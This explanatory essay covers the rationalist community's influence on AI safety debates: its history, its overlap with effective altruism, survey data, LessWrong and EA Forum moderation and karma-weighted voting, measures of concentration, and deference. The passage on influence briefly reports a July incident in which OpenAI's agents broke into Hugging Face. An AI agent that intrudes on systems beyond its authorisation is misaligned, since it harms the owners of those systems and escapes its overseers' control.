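# The rationalist community's influence on AI safety, and how informal online communities shape the debate

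## Who are the rationalists, and what is claimed about their influence?

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who want to reason better and have long worried about advanced artificial intelligence. It centres on LessWrong, a web forum that opened in 2009, and also includes Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten and other smaller blogs. Members of the community were among the first to argue that AI could cause human extinction. People who share its reading and vocabulary now work in AI companies, research institutes, grantmaking foundations and policy groups, especially in AI safety, the community's term for work to prevent catastrophic harm from very capable AI systems.

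The extent of the rationalists' influence became a political question in the United States in 2026. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, September 2026) reported that top voices in the Trump administration had turned on effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with the rationalists. According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics of that attack called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. Effective altruism also faces hostility from the left. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

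### From mailing lists to LessWrong

The rationalist community grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. In the 1990s transhumanists argued on the Extropians mailing list. Its posters included Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and opened his own mailing list, SL4, in 2001. The initials stand for "shock level four", his label for people no longer startled by the prospect of superhuman machines.

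Yudkowsky at first wanted to build such a machine as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that a system far more capable than people would probably destroy them unless its designers had first worked out how to give it the right goals. He also came to think that most people reasoned too badly to see the problem, which is partly why he began writing about reasoning. The worry about AI therefore came before the forum, which was partly meant to address it.

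In 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgement, and Yudkowsky became one of its main contributors. *Rat Traps*, Han's critical essay on rationalist writing, traces the genre to that blog's comments section. Yudkowsky spun LessWrong off from Overcoming Bias in 2009. His posts, known as the Sequences, cover probability, quantum physics, the foundations of ethics and the difficulty of changing one's mind, and they became the community's founding texts. He then wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction whose hero applies the same lessons. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 22% of respondents said they had found the site through it, more than through any other route.

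The forum's best writers soon left to start their own blogs. The most widely read became Slate Star Codex, which Alexander, a psychiatrist, opened in 2013. He closed it in 2020 and began Astral Codex Ten the next year. He still takes sides in the AI debate. In autumn 2026 he published *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, in which he told the psychologist that each generation of models had outperformed the last and that models would eventually outperform people.

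LessWrong declined as its authors scattered. A small team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site in 2017 and added the AI Alignment Forum in 2018. The forum is a sister site for technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. That team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, California. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes Lighthaven as the community's default conference centre and clubhouse.

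The core also includes two older organisations. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked for many years on the mathematics of alignment and now spends much of its effort warning the public. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, develops exercises in clear thinking and teaches them at workshops. Yudkowsky does not run the forum or its social life. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a rationalist's account of the community's worst offshoots, reports that Yudkowsky has consistently avoided community-building, from the first shared house to Lightcone.

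### What rationalists do with an argument

The community takes its method from Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing a degree of belief when evidence arrives. To apply it, a person multiplies the odds they gave a claim before seeing the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should end at 3 to 4, or about 43%. Few people do this calculation in daily life, but the habit of putting numbers on beliefs is common throughout the community, and it produced "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

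Brennan says rationalists also prize "taking ideas seriously", which means following a belief to all its implications and acting on them, and "agency", the readiness to pursue a goal by unusual means. These virtues help explain how a chain of reasoning on a blog could lead readers to change careers or give away large sums. Brennan also blames them for much of what has gone wrong at the community's fringe, since acting on an unusual theory is dangerous if the theory is false.

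### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) began with charity. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save a child abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. EA adds evidence about how much good different charities do. Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the movement's founders at Oxford found that some charities do hundreds of times more good than others. If so, the choice of charity matters far more than the size of the gift.

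The movement's first organisations began in the late 2000s, according to an AFP explainer that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried in October 2026. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance in 2007 to launch GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement now has three large causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

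Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, gives one reason to care about the last of these. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, and that some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the project saves a million lives, which is more than almost any charity can hope to save. The argument depends heavily on two premises, and critics reject one or the other: that people who may never exist count as much as people alive today, and that anyone can know that a project changes the odds by so little.

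Fear of AI does not depend on either premise. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off much of that autumn's debate, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Extinction that soon would be a catastrophe for people alive today, whatever one thinks of future generations, so critics who refute longtermism have not yet answered the rationalists.

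Accounts differ on how AI became a concern of EA. Singer says the movement began with poverty and later widened its concerns. A passage in the Astral Codex Ten archive, indexed under *EA*, instead describes something like a merger at the start between people fighting malaria and transhumanist groups concerned with the far future. The AFP explainer in The Standard gives the rationalists much of the credit for EA's focus on AI, and says the two movements overlap heavily in people and ideas.

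Rationalism and effective altruism (EA) overlap only partly. Rationalism is about how to think, while EA is about how to help. A rationalist need not be an altruist, and many effective altruists work on malaria or chicken farming and never read LessWrong. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present but that global health has received much more of the money for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). In the 2024 LessWrong census, 26% of respondents called themselves members of the EA community, 31% chose "sorta", and 43% said no.

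New Humanist's *The rationalist murders* calls effective altruism a frequent gateway into the rationalist world. The census gives little support to this claim, because only 5% of respondents had come to LessWrong through an EA site, compared with 17% through Alexander's blogs.

### How many there are, who they are and where they live

Nobody knows how many rationalists there are, and the closest thing to a count comes from two voluntary surveys. Alexander started the LessWrong census in 2009, and a successor who writes as Screwtape runs it now. It drew 1,636 responses in 2013, 3,083 in 2016, when the organisers aimed it at the "diaspora" of people who had left for other blogs, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The survey of Astral Codex Ten readers is much larger, with 5,975 respondents according to *ACX Survey Results 2025*.

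The swings in the number of responses reflect publicity more than changes in the community. Screwtape advertised the 2023 census in one place after another to see the effect, and reported in *2023 survey results* (2024) that responses rose and fell accordingly. The low figure for 2024 followed a December in which the organiser had little time to publicise the census. Screwtape ran another census from December 2025 to January 2026, announced in *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, but by June 2026 the forum's index, LessWrong's *Surveys*, listed no results for it, so the 2024 figures are the latest available for the forum.

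The respondents were mostly young, male and technical. Their median age was 31. Of those who answered, 92% gave their sex at birth as male and 78% described themselves as white and non-Hispanic. More than half worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. About 62% leaned towards consequentialism, the view that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. Although the community's institutions cluster around Berkeley, about half of the respondents lived outside the United States, including 6 or 7% each in Britain, Canada and Germany.

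The community has a reputation for libertarianism, which the surveys only partly support. In the 2024 census, 36% of respondents chose "liberal" as their political label, 28% "libertarian", 18% "social democrat" and 5% "conservative". Han cites similar results from the Astral Codex Ten survey of the same year, with fewer libertarians (about 20%) and more social democrats (30%). Effective altruists resemble rationalists in age and race but include more women. In the 2024 EA Survey, 69% of respondents were men, 75% were white and the median age was again 31.

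Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, may not represent the whole rationalist community, since a person can subscribe for his essays on psychiatry and have no interest in LessWrong or AI. Screwtape, in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025), treats either the blog's readers or LessWrong's users as a reasonable approximation of the community, and admits to not worrying much about the difference. The two groups do overlap. In *2022 Survey Results*, 48% of LessWrong respondents had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey.

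Both surveys miss people, which limits what they can show about influence. Casual readers seldom answer. In the 2024 census, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached LessWrong's front page, which Screwtape attributed to the kind of person who takes the survey. People who have drifted away or who dislike the label are probably missing too. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can tell how many respondents run a grant programme, lead a team at an AI company or advise a minister. A few hundred people in such positions could have more influence than all the other readers combined, yet they would barely affect the totals.

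### Why membership is hard to define

Rationalists and effective altruists have no formal membership, so anyone who wants to count them must choose a test of who belongs, and different tests give different counts. The 2024 census includes several such tests. For each one, the table gives the share of respondents who pass, out of those who answered the question.

| Test of membership | Share who pass |
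|---|---|
| Calls themselves a member of the LessWrong community, or "sorta" one | 88% |
| Has a LessWrong account | 84% |
| Calls themselves a member without qualification | 45% |
| Has written a post on LessWrong | 41% |
| Has been to a LessWrong meetup | 35% |
| Has given money to Lightcone | 18% |
| Has found a job or an employee through the community | 13% |
| Has had a relationship with someone they met through it | 9% |
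| Has attended a full CFAR-style workshop | 7% |

Even among people who cared enough about LessWrong to fill in a long questionnaire, the count is twelve times higher under the loosest test than under the strictest.

Each test also has its own flaw. A forum account shows only that somebody once wanted to comment, and critics and journalists open accounts too. A past grant reflects a funder's opinion of a piece of work, but the recipient may share none of the funder's beliefs. Friendship is an even worse test because the social world is so tight. Brennan's interviewees for a single article included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend.

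Self-description is an unreliable way to classify people who have reasons to deny the label, though it looks fairer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, says that he is not part of EA. But the AFP explainer in The Standard notes that he once shared a home with Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, who is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. AFP's later report in Khaleej Times says that Amodei is considered a key figure in the movement's early days. His history and family ties put him close to the centre of a movement he says he is not part of. How he is classified now matters in practice, because *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports an effort by the president's allies to make him the face of AI "doomerism".

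*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student-run newspaper The Stanford Review, uses the broadest definition of the EA network in the 2026 debate. It counts old forum accounts, previous jobs, grants, marriages and former romances as signs that a person belongs, and even lists an account that a research institute holds in its own name. Almost anyone who has worked on AI safety in California would meet this definition, which makes it hard to avoid concluding that EA people are behind a given event.

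The definition of membership also affects whose actions the community is blamed for. Brennan says that the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, the best known being the Zizians, whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. New Humanist reports at least seven deaths and no more than a dozen members. Critics such as Duncan, in the hostile history *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), treat abuse and extremism as products of the community and ask why the public should trust its alumni on AI. Brennan, an insider, finds the community as a whole "remarkably functional". Critics who count the Zizians as members when assigning blame, and defenders who count every engineer worried about AI when assigning credit, are both choosing the definition that suits them.

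### Four claims about influence

People who say that rationalists have too much influence may mean that a few people dominate the forums, that the community is over-represented in AI safety, that it changes what companies and governments do, or that it acts as a coordinated body. None of these claims establishes whether AI is dangerous. Talking Points Memo considers the popular versions of these philosophies a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, but concedes that it does not follow that "AI is fine".

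Dominance of the forums is the easiest to measure. LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum keep public records of who posts, who replies and how readers score each contribution, so a researcher can calculate what share of attention the top ten or hundred authors receive. Brooks, for example, ranked EA Forum authors with PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results, which gives a high score to people whom other high-scoring people link to. Researchers would need to compare such results with those for other websites, because a small minority writes most of the material on nearly all of them. They would also need evidence of what readers believe, since people may read an author widely but disagree with them. And ten people could dominate a forum that nobody outside it pays attention to.

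Over-representation is the community's share of the people who work in AI safety divided by its share of a comparison group, such as machine-learning researchers in general. Both shares depend on who counts as a member. If AI safety researchers answered as the census respondents did, 26% would be effective altruists by the strict reading and 57% by the loose one, so the ratio could double without any change in who works in the field. The community's share of AI safety also depends on how the field is defined. Under the narrow definition, which covers catastrophic risk from very capable systems, the community helped to create the field and will naturally make up much of it. A wider definition that included reliability engineering, security, and research on bias would lower the share.

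In 2024, AE Studio ran separate surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists, with about 375 participants in total, but the participants were volunteers, so the surveys can't establish the true share of rationalists in the field. Journalists mostly rely on impressions. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* describes rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as "simultaneously ubiquitous" among those who build AI and those who warn about it. If that is right, the community's influence is hard to summarize, because its members would be pushing both to speed up AI development and to slow it down. Rationalists may also adopt their employer's aims, so a company that employs many of them may behave much like its rivals.

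To show that the community changes decisions, one has to identify a particular decision, trace a route from the community to the person who made it, and give some reason to think that person would otherwise have chosen differently. An example from autumn 2026 shows how hard the last step is. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Representative Greg Casar took up the fear of extinction directly from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. That route is clear, but Mowshowitz also credits the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, and then Coxon's resignation, with bringing lawmakers to the table, so a congressman who had never read the book might have asked for the same meetings.

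Coordination is the most serious accusation and requires the most specific proof. One would expect shared friends, shared funders and events in quick succession both from a conspiracy and from people who have read the same books and are reacting to the same news. Telling the two apart takes evidence of a plan, such as messages that assign tasks, decisions that bind several organisations, or penalties for those who break ranks. The Stanford Review alleges a premeditated effort, but its evidence consists of connections between the people and organisations involved and the timing of events.

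Public quarrels are evidence against the idea that the community acts as a single body. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 in the tens of percent, yet in Shapira's *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World* he calls people trying to pause AI "bad people". In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Yudkowsky of damaging the cause's reputation and of having once planned to "usurp the entire world" by building a superintelligence himself. These quarrels do not rule out a smaller group inside the community that plans together, as campaigners of every kind do. But an accuser would have to name that group and show what it did, rather than simply point to the thousands of people who read the same websites.

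## Who decides what gets read on the forums?

On LessWrong, a small team of moderators decides which posts visitors see by default and which few go out by email. Users rank the rest by voting, and a user's vote counts for more if other people have upvoted that user's writing. The EA Forum adopted this voting system from LessWrong, so the arguments about it apply to both.

### From submission to a mass email

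Anyone can open a LessWrong account in under a minute, but a moderator reviews new users when they first post or comment. According to the site's FAQ, published in 2019 and updated piecemeal since, moderators may reject a newcomer's writing if they think it is a poor fit. The rejected text appears in a separate section of the site.

Moderators also sort every new post, whoever wrote it, into spam, "Personal blogpost" or "Frontpage". A Frontpage post has to be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. Personal blogposts can be about anything, including divisive subjects and the community's own affairs, but they appear in the homepage's list of latest posts only if a reader ticks a box to include them. Even a good post that responds to the week's AI news with a call to action may therefore reach few people. Moderators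 have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a post explains or persuades.

Once a post is on the front page, readers decide how prominent it is by voting. Each post or comment has a karma score, which is the sum of the votes on it, and a user's karma is the total for everything they have written. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. In 2022 it added a second pair of buttons to comments, for agreement and disagreement. Agreement votes don't count towards karma, so a reader can upvote a well-argued comment and still mark it as wrong.

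LessWrong orders its front page with a formula from Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. New posts start near the top and sink as they age, but those with more karma sink more slowly. Early votes matter a great deal because a post that stays visible has more chances to collect votes. Comments have a similar problem. One user complained under the FAQ that most readers look only at the top-scoring comments, so a good comment that arrives late seldom catches up, and suggested ranking comments by upvotes per view instead.

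The EA Forum also sorts its front page by karma and recency. This would favor posts about the movement itself, which attract votes from nearly everyone, over technical posts on malaria or AI, which interest only some readers. According to *Follow and filter topics (& an update to the “Community” topic)*, the forum therefore ranks posts tagged "Community" lower by default, and logged-in users can choose to see more or less of any topic.

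Moderators control curation, which gives posts their widest distribution on LessWrong. Each week they pick about three Frontpage posts they consider especially well written, insightful or important, mark them with a star and email them to subscribers. The list had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically more than half of them open the email, so a curated post gets at least 15,000 potential readers. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post for Lightcone, counts roughly 30,000 additional posts between 2017 and 2024. At three a week, moderators would have curated about 1,100 in those seven years, or fewer than one in 25.

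LessWrong's annual review gives older posts another chance to be read. Users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write assessments of them and vote on which have held up. The delay lets people judge an argument after the excitement around it has passed, though the voters are again the site's established users.

The Alignment Forum is stricter: anyone can read it, but its administrators choose who may post there directly. Other people write on LessWrong, and moderators can promote their posts to the Alignment Forum. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, where readers see two karma scores, one from LessWrong users in general and one from a selected group of researchers with Alignment Forum voting rights.

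Moderators can also delete comments, lock threads, ban users, limit how often someone posts, cancel a person's past votes, and hide a heated thread from the homepage's feed of recent comments. LessWrong has no complete written policy for these decisions. The team judges each situation individually and usually explains its reasoning in public, an approach it compares to case law. The moderators are the site's core staff and a few others, and the FAQ describes no process for becoming one.

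Authors can moderate comments on their own Personal blogposts once they have 50 karma, and on their Frontpage posts once they have 2,000. They can delete comments and ban particular users from commenting on any of their posts. They must first announce one of three moderation styles, the strictest of which is called "Reign of Terror". An established writer can therefore keep a persistent critic out of the comments, where readers of the post would be most likely to see the criticism, though the critic can still write a separate post.

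### What one vote is worth

Users can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. The table gives the points each adds or removes, according to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024. EA Forum's *Vote strength* lists the same values.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
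| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

No user has yet reached the top three levels. On LessWrong's leaderboard in June 2026, only Yudkowsky had more than 100,000 karma, which gave him a strong vote of 13 points. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, had 12 points, five users had 11, and another nineteen had 10.

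Suppose four newcomers each upvote a comment, giving it 4 points if we ignore the author's own vote. A veteran with 25,000 karma then strongly downvotes it, and the score falls to −6, although four of the five voters liked the comment. It would take ten newcomers to cancel the veteran's vote, even if they voted strongly, because a strong vote from someone with no karma is also worth 1 point. If a hundred newcomers had upvoted the comment, the veteran would have reduced its score only from 100 to 90. Vote strength matters most where few people vote, usually on new posts, in long comment threads and on subjects that interest a minority.

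Posts by senior users also start with more points. Authors strongly upvote their own posts by default, as a user points out in LessWrong's discussion of the table, so a new post by someone with 25,000 karma begins at 10 points and a newcomer's first post at 1. On a quiet day, that gap could determine which post stays near the top long enough for others to notice it.

Veterans' influence depends on how often they cast strong votes, which they do by holding the button down. A veteran's normal vote counts for at most twice as much as a newcomer's. The same user checked six weeks of their own voting and found that they had cast strong votes on fewer than 2% of comments and between 5% and 25% of posts. But they said they often vote strongly during community controversies. If other veterans do the same, weighted voting has little effect on routine discussion and much more on arguments about how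 the community should run itself.

### Two ways to measure concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, the fraction of all points that the leading writers hold. If five writers split 100 points 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2, the top writer's share is 80%. This figure doesn't show how the remaining points are divided. It would still be 80% if the other four writers had 5 points each.

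The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. To calculate it, take the difference between every pair of writers, ignoring the sign, and add up the differences. Then divide by the square of the number of writers times their average score. In symbols, with n writers, scores x and mean μ:

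G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all distinct pairs) / (n²μ)

In the example, the top writer differs from the others by 70, 75, 77 and 78 points, or 300 in all. The second writer differs from the three below by 5, 7 and 8, which adds 20. The remaining pairs differ by 2, 3 and 1, bringing the total to 326. The mean is 20 and n² is 25, so the Gini coefficient is 326/(20 × 25), or about 0.65. If the bottom four writers had 5 points each, the coefficient would fall to 0.60. With five people, it cannot exceed 0.8.

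The Gini coefficient depends heavily on who is in the group. Adding five readers who have accounts but no points raises it from 0.65 to 0.83, even though the writers' points stay the same. LessWrong's leaderboard covers 185,779 users. If most of those accounts have little or no karma, a Gini coefficient for all of them would be close to 1, and it would mainly reflect the fact that most account holders rarely write. Anyone who quotes such a figure should say whether it covers all accounts, all commenters or only people who have published a post.

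### How unequal attention is on the forums

The best available measurement is for the EA Forum. Brooks collected its posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, treated each comment as a link from the commenter to the post's author, and used these links to calculate PageRank scores. The calculation gives everyone the same starting score, divides each person's score among the authors they have commented on in proportion to the number of comments, and repeats this step until the scores settle.

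Toby Tremlett came first, followed by Vasco Grilo and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Tremlett is the content strategist at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, and starting discussions is part of his job. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest funder, attracted far less discussion under its own name. It came 37th, with Grilo scoring 8.9 times as high and Bentham's Bulldog 6.2 times as high.

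Attention on the EA Forum is clearly unequal, but Brooks's results do not suggest that AI safety leaders control it. Grilo writes often about animal welfare and how to compare it with other causes. Brooks also found that "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk" in July 2025, because some users were debating the suffering of tiny soil animals. A high score does not show agreement, because hostile and admiring comments both create links. A top share or a Gini coefficient cannot be calculated from ratios between authors without everyone else's scores.

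No comparable study of LessWrong has been found, but the site's leaderboard partly shows how karma is distributed. Yudkowsky had 163,110 karma, twice as much as Gwern and ten times as much as the user in 50th place. The top ten users held 41% of the top fifty's karma. Their share of all karma on the site is unknown, because the leaderboard gives no total.

Karma also accumulates over a user's whole history, so the list mixes current writers with people who were prominent a decade ago. It includes Habryka, who runs the site, in fifth place, and David Gerard, a long-standing public critic of the rationalists, in 48th. High karma therefore doesn't prove that a user is loyal to the community or still gets attention. A better study would count votes and replies over a recent period and report results separately for posts about AI. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* includes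 an older EA Forum list that shows how much the two sites differ. Its top user had 16,729 karma, about as much as the user in 46th place on LessWrong in 2026. That total gave the EA Forum user a strong vote worth 9 points.

Concentration of this kind is normal online. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) examined X, YouTube and Gab, a social network with much looser moderation. Their datasets covered topics including *Game of Thrones*, football and the war in Ukraine, the last with tens of millions of posts. For each five-day period in a dataset, they found the typical number of likes or comments that each user's posts received, then calculated how unequal those numbers were across users.

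An ordinary Gini coefficient is almost always close to 1 on such platforms, which makes it useless for comparison. The researchers therefore added one to each score and took the logarithm before calculating the coefficient, which shrinks the gap between the top scorer and everyone else. For the five writers above, this adjustment cuts the coefficient from 0.65 to 0.27. Even after the adjustment, many of the platforms' results were close to 1, which can happen only if most users receive almost nothing. The values changed little over time and were similar for different subjects on the same platform. Attention was also more concentrated than posting.

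Pecile and colleagues conclude that inequality comes from the limits of human attention and the way platforms allocate visibility. If that is right, a few writers would still attract most of the readers on LessWrong even if it abolished weighted votes. The study cannot show whether weighted votes increase inequality, because none of its platforms gives senior users stronger votes. This evidence also cannot be used to rank the EA Forum against X, because Brooks measured links between people over two years and the platform study measured reactions over a few days. A critic who wants to show that the forums are unusually closed would have to apply the same measure to the forums and to other platforms.

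### The dispute over weighted votes

Unequal attention may be normal, but turning past popularity into formal voting power is much less common. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, asked EA Forum users in April 2025 whether vote power should scale with karma. He worried that this scaling leads to groupthink, because people who express the dominant view collect karma and use their stronger votes to raise similar views and bury others. Dissenters then see their comments disappear and stop writing. He admitted that this was hard to prove and said he was a little ambivalent, because weighting also makes it harder to cheat with fake accounts.

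Knight Lee, a participant, illustrated the feedback argument with a faction of 67 people and another of 33, each upvoting only its own members. With equal votes, comments from the larger faction get about twice as much karma. If vote strength rose in direct proportion to karma, the larger faction's votes would soon be twice as strong, so its comments would get four times as much karma, then eight times, then sixteen. Lee added that the real system is not proportional. In the table, doubling a user's karma from 5,000 to 10,000 raises a strong vote only from 8 to 9 points, so the larger faction's advantage would grow from 2 to 1 to about 2.25 to 1 and then more or less stop. The feedback is weak, at least among users who already have a few thousand karma. It is stronger near the bottom of the scale, where going from 10 to 1,000 karma triples the strength of a user's strong vote.

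Another participant, Bob Jacobs, also objected to the incentives, because a downvote on this forum reduces the author's future voting power. He said that after he argued against "human biodiversity" (HBD), a label for claims about genetic differences between races, other users downvoted his older writing. The forum's rules forbid this, but votes are normally private even from administrators unless they suspect an abuse such as mass downvoting, so someone who does it sparingly is unlikely to be caught.

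A user called Jason was less troubled by the scale than by how the forum adds up votes. In one of his examples, three people cast strong downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 points and nine people cast normal upvotes of 2 points each. The score is −6, although three quarters of the voters approved. The nine could have cast strong votes in response, but had no way of knowing they were the majority. He suggested that the site count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when it decides whether to hide something. Under that rule the three downvotes would be worth 9, 2 and 2, the score would be +5, and the post would stay visible.

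Tremlett defended the present system, saying that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable because experienced users push bad material out of sight before staff have to deal with it. He agreed with most of the negative scores he saw, and thought that people with high karma usually had good taste in forum content. His experience is relevant, but he works for the organisation that runs the forum and attracts more discussion there than anyone else. A user called titotal replied that the Reddit forum for Microsoft Excel is about three times as active and relies entirely on volunteer moderators. titotal thought high karma mostly goes to people who comment a lot in the forum's preferred tone. Jason answered that the Excel forum probably never has to handle anything like the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor.

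The main reason for weighting votes by karma is to protect a forum from sudden influxes of new users. In the LessWrong discussion of the vote table, one user recalled that the site introduced weighting partly to stop waves of new members from swamping its culture. In the EA Forum debate, Stan Pinsent thought weighting had probably served that forum well when usage grew rapidly in 2021 and 2022. This is a reasonable defence if the existing culture is worth protecting, but weighting also puts newcomers at a disadvantage when they are right and the regulars are wrong. A site could also protect itself by giving very new accounts weak votes, without distinguishing between a user with 2,000 karma and one with 50,000. Michael Dickens proposed something close to this, with vote strength rising until a user reaches 1,000 karma and then staying level.

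There is little evidence on whether high-karma users are better judges. In the same project as Brooks, Alejandro Botas had language models grade the reasoning and evidence in about a quarter of the EA Forum's posts since 2024. The grades correlated with karma, and more capable models produced higher correlations. This suggests that karma reflects more than popularity, but it isn't independent proof that karma tracks quality, because Botas treated a closer match with karma as a sign of a better grader. He suggested asking philosophers to grade the same posts, which would be a fairer test.

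Other participants looked for signs that the system had gone wrong. Abraham Rowe said that it had operated long enough for any entrenchment to be visible, and that he still regularly saw controversial posts change people's minds. Rían O'M noted that Habryka had the second-highest karma on the EA Forum despite being one of the fiercest critics of the organisation behind it, and proposed checking whether the most upvoted posts match the opinions of the highest-karma users. These observations are evidence against a strict orthodoxy, but a forum that tolerates a famous critic could still discourage critics who are unknown.

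The operators could answer part of the question by recounting old votes at one point each to see which posts and comments would have ranked differently. A small difference would suggest that the weighting does little harm and little good. The recount would leave out anyone who had given up on the forum before voting. Jacobs, who said the karma system had largely driven him away, warned that the poll had the same flaw.

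## Do members defer to a few people?

Deference means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons. Beliefs can spread through a forum this way, whereas votes only determine what users see. People routinely defer to doctors and bridge engineers. Deference can mislead a community when many members defer to the same few people and then treat one another's agreement as independent evidence.

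In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) says that newcomers to AI risk should defer a little to someone they respect who has spent years on the subject and believes that catastrophe is likely. Deference is safest when the expert gets regular feedback. A doctor often learns within weeks whether a treatment worked, but nobody can build up a record of correct forecasts of human extinction. Followers have to judge a forecaster by their reputation, arguments and predictions about other things.

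### How copying can look like agreement

An information cascade begins when people's best choice is to ignore their private information and copy the people before them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn whether to adopt something new. Each has a private hint about whether it is any good and can see the earlier choices, but not the hints behind them.

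Ann follows her hint. If she adopts and Bob's hint is also favourable, he adopts too. If his hint is unfavourable, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. Carol can infer that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so she adopts even if her own hint is unfavourable. The next person therefore can't learn anything about Carol's hint from her choice. That person is in the same position Carol was in, so everyone after Carol adopts too.

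Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time. Ann and Bob both choose correctly in 59.5% of cases and both choose wrongly in 19.5%. In the remaining 21% they split, and the process starts again with Carol. The crowd ends up wrong about 25% of the time (19.5 divided by 79), no matter how many people join the line. One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand people in a cascade are only slightly more reliable than one. If a hundred of them had shared their hints and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

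Cascades are also fragile. If Carol's own hint is unfavourable, she is only about 57% sure that adopting is right, and a little new public evidence would change her mind. A strict cascade is therefore a poor explanation for the rationalists' basic worry about AI, which has survived more than two decades of public argument.

The forums also differ from the model because people who post there publish their reasons. In the model, people eventually settle on the right answer when everyone can see the hints as well as the choices. Copying may even help. In the experiment reported in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), all the evidence was public, so seeing what others did with it would not have helped perfectly rational participants, but it did help the actual ones.

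The danger is greater when people repeat a number without the reasons for it, as they often do with p(doom) and "timelines" (forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive). In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out for themselves. If so, members were treating one another's views as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". The people behind Carol know that she copied, so her choice doesn't make them more confident, but forum users often can't tell who has copied whom and may become more confident each time they hear the same forecast.

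### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

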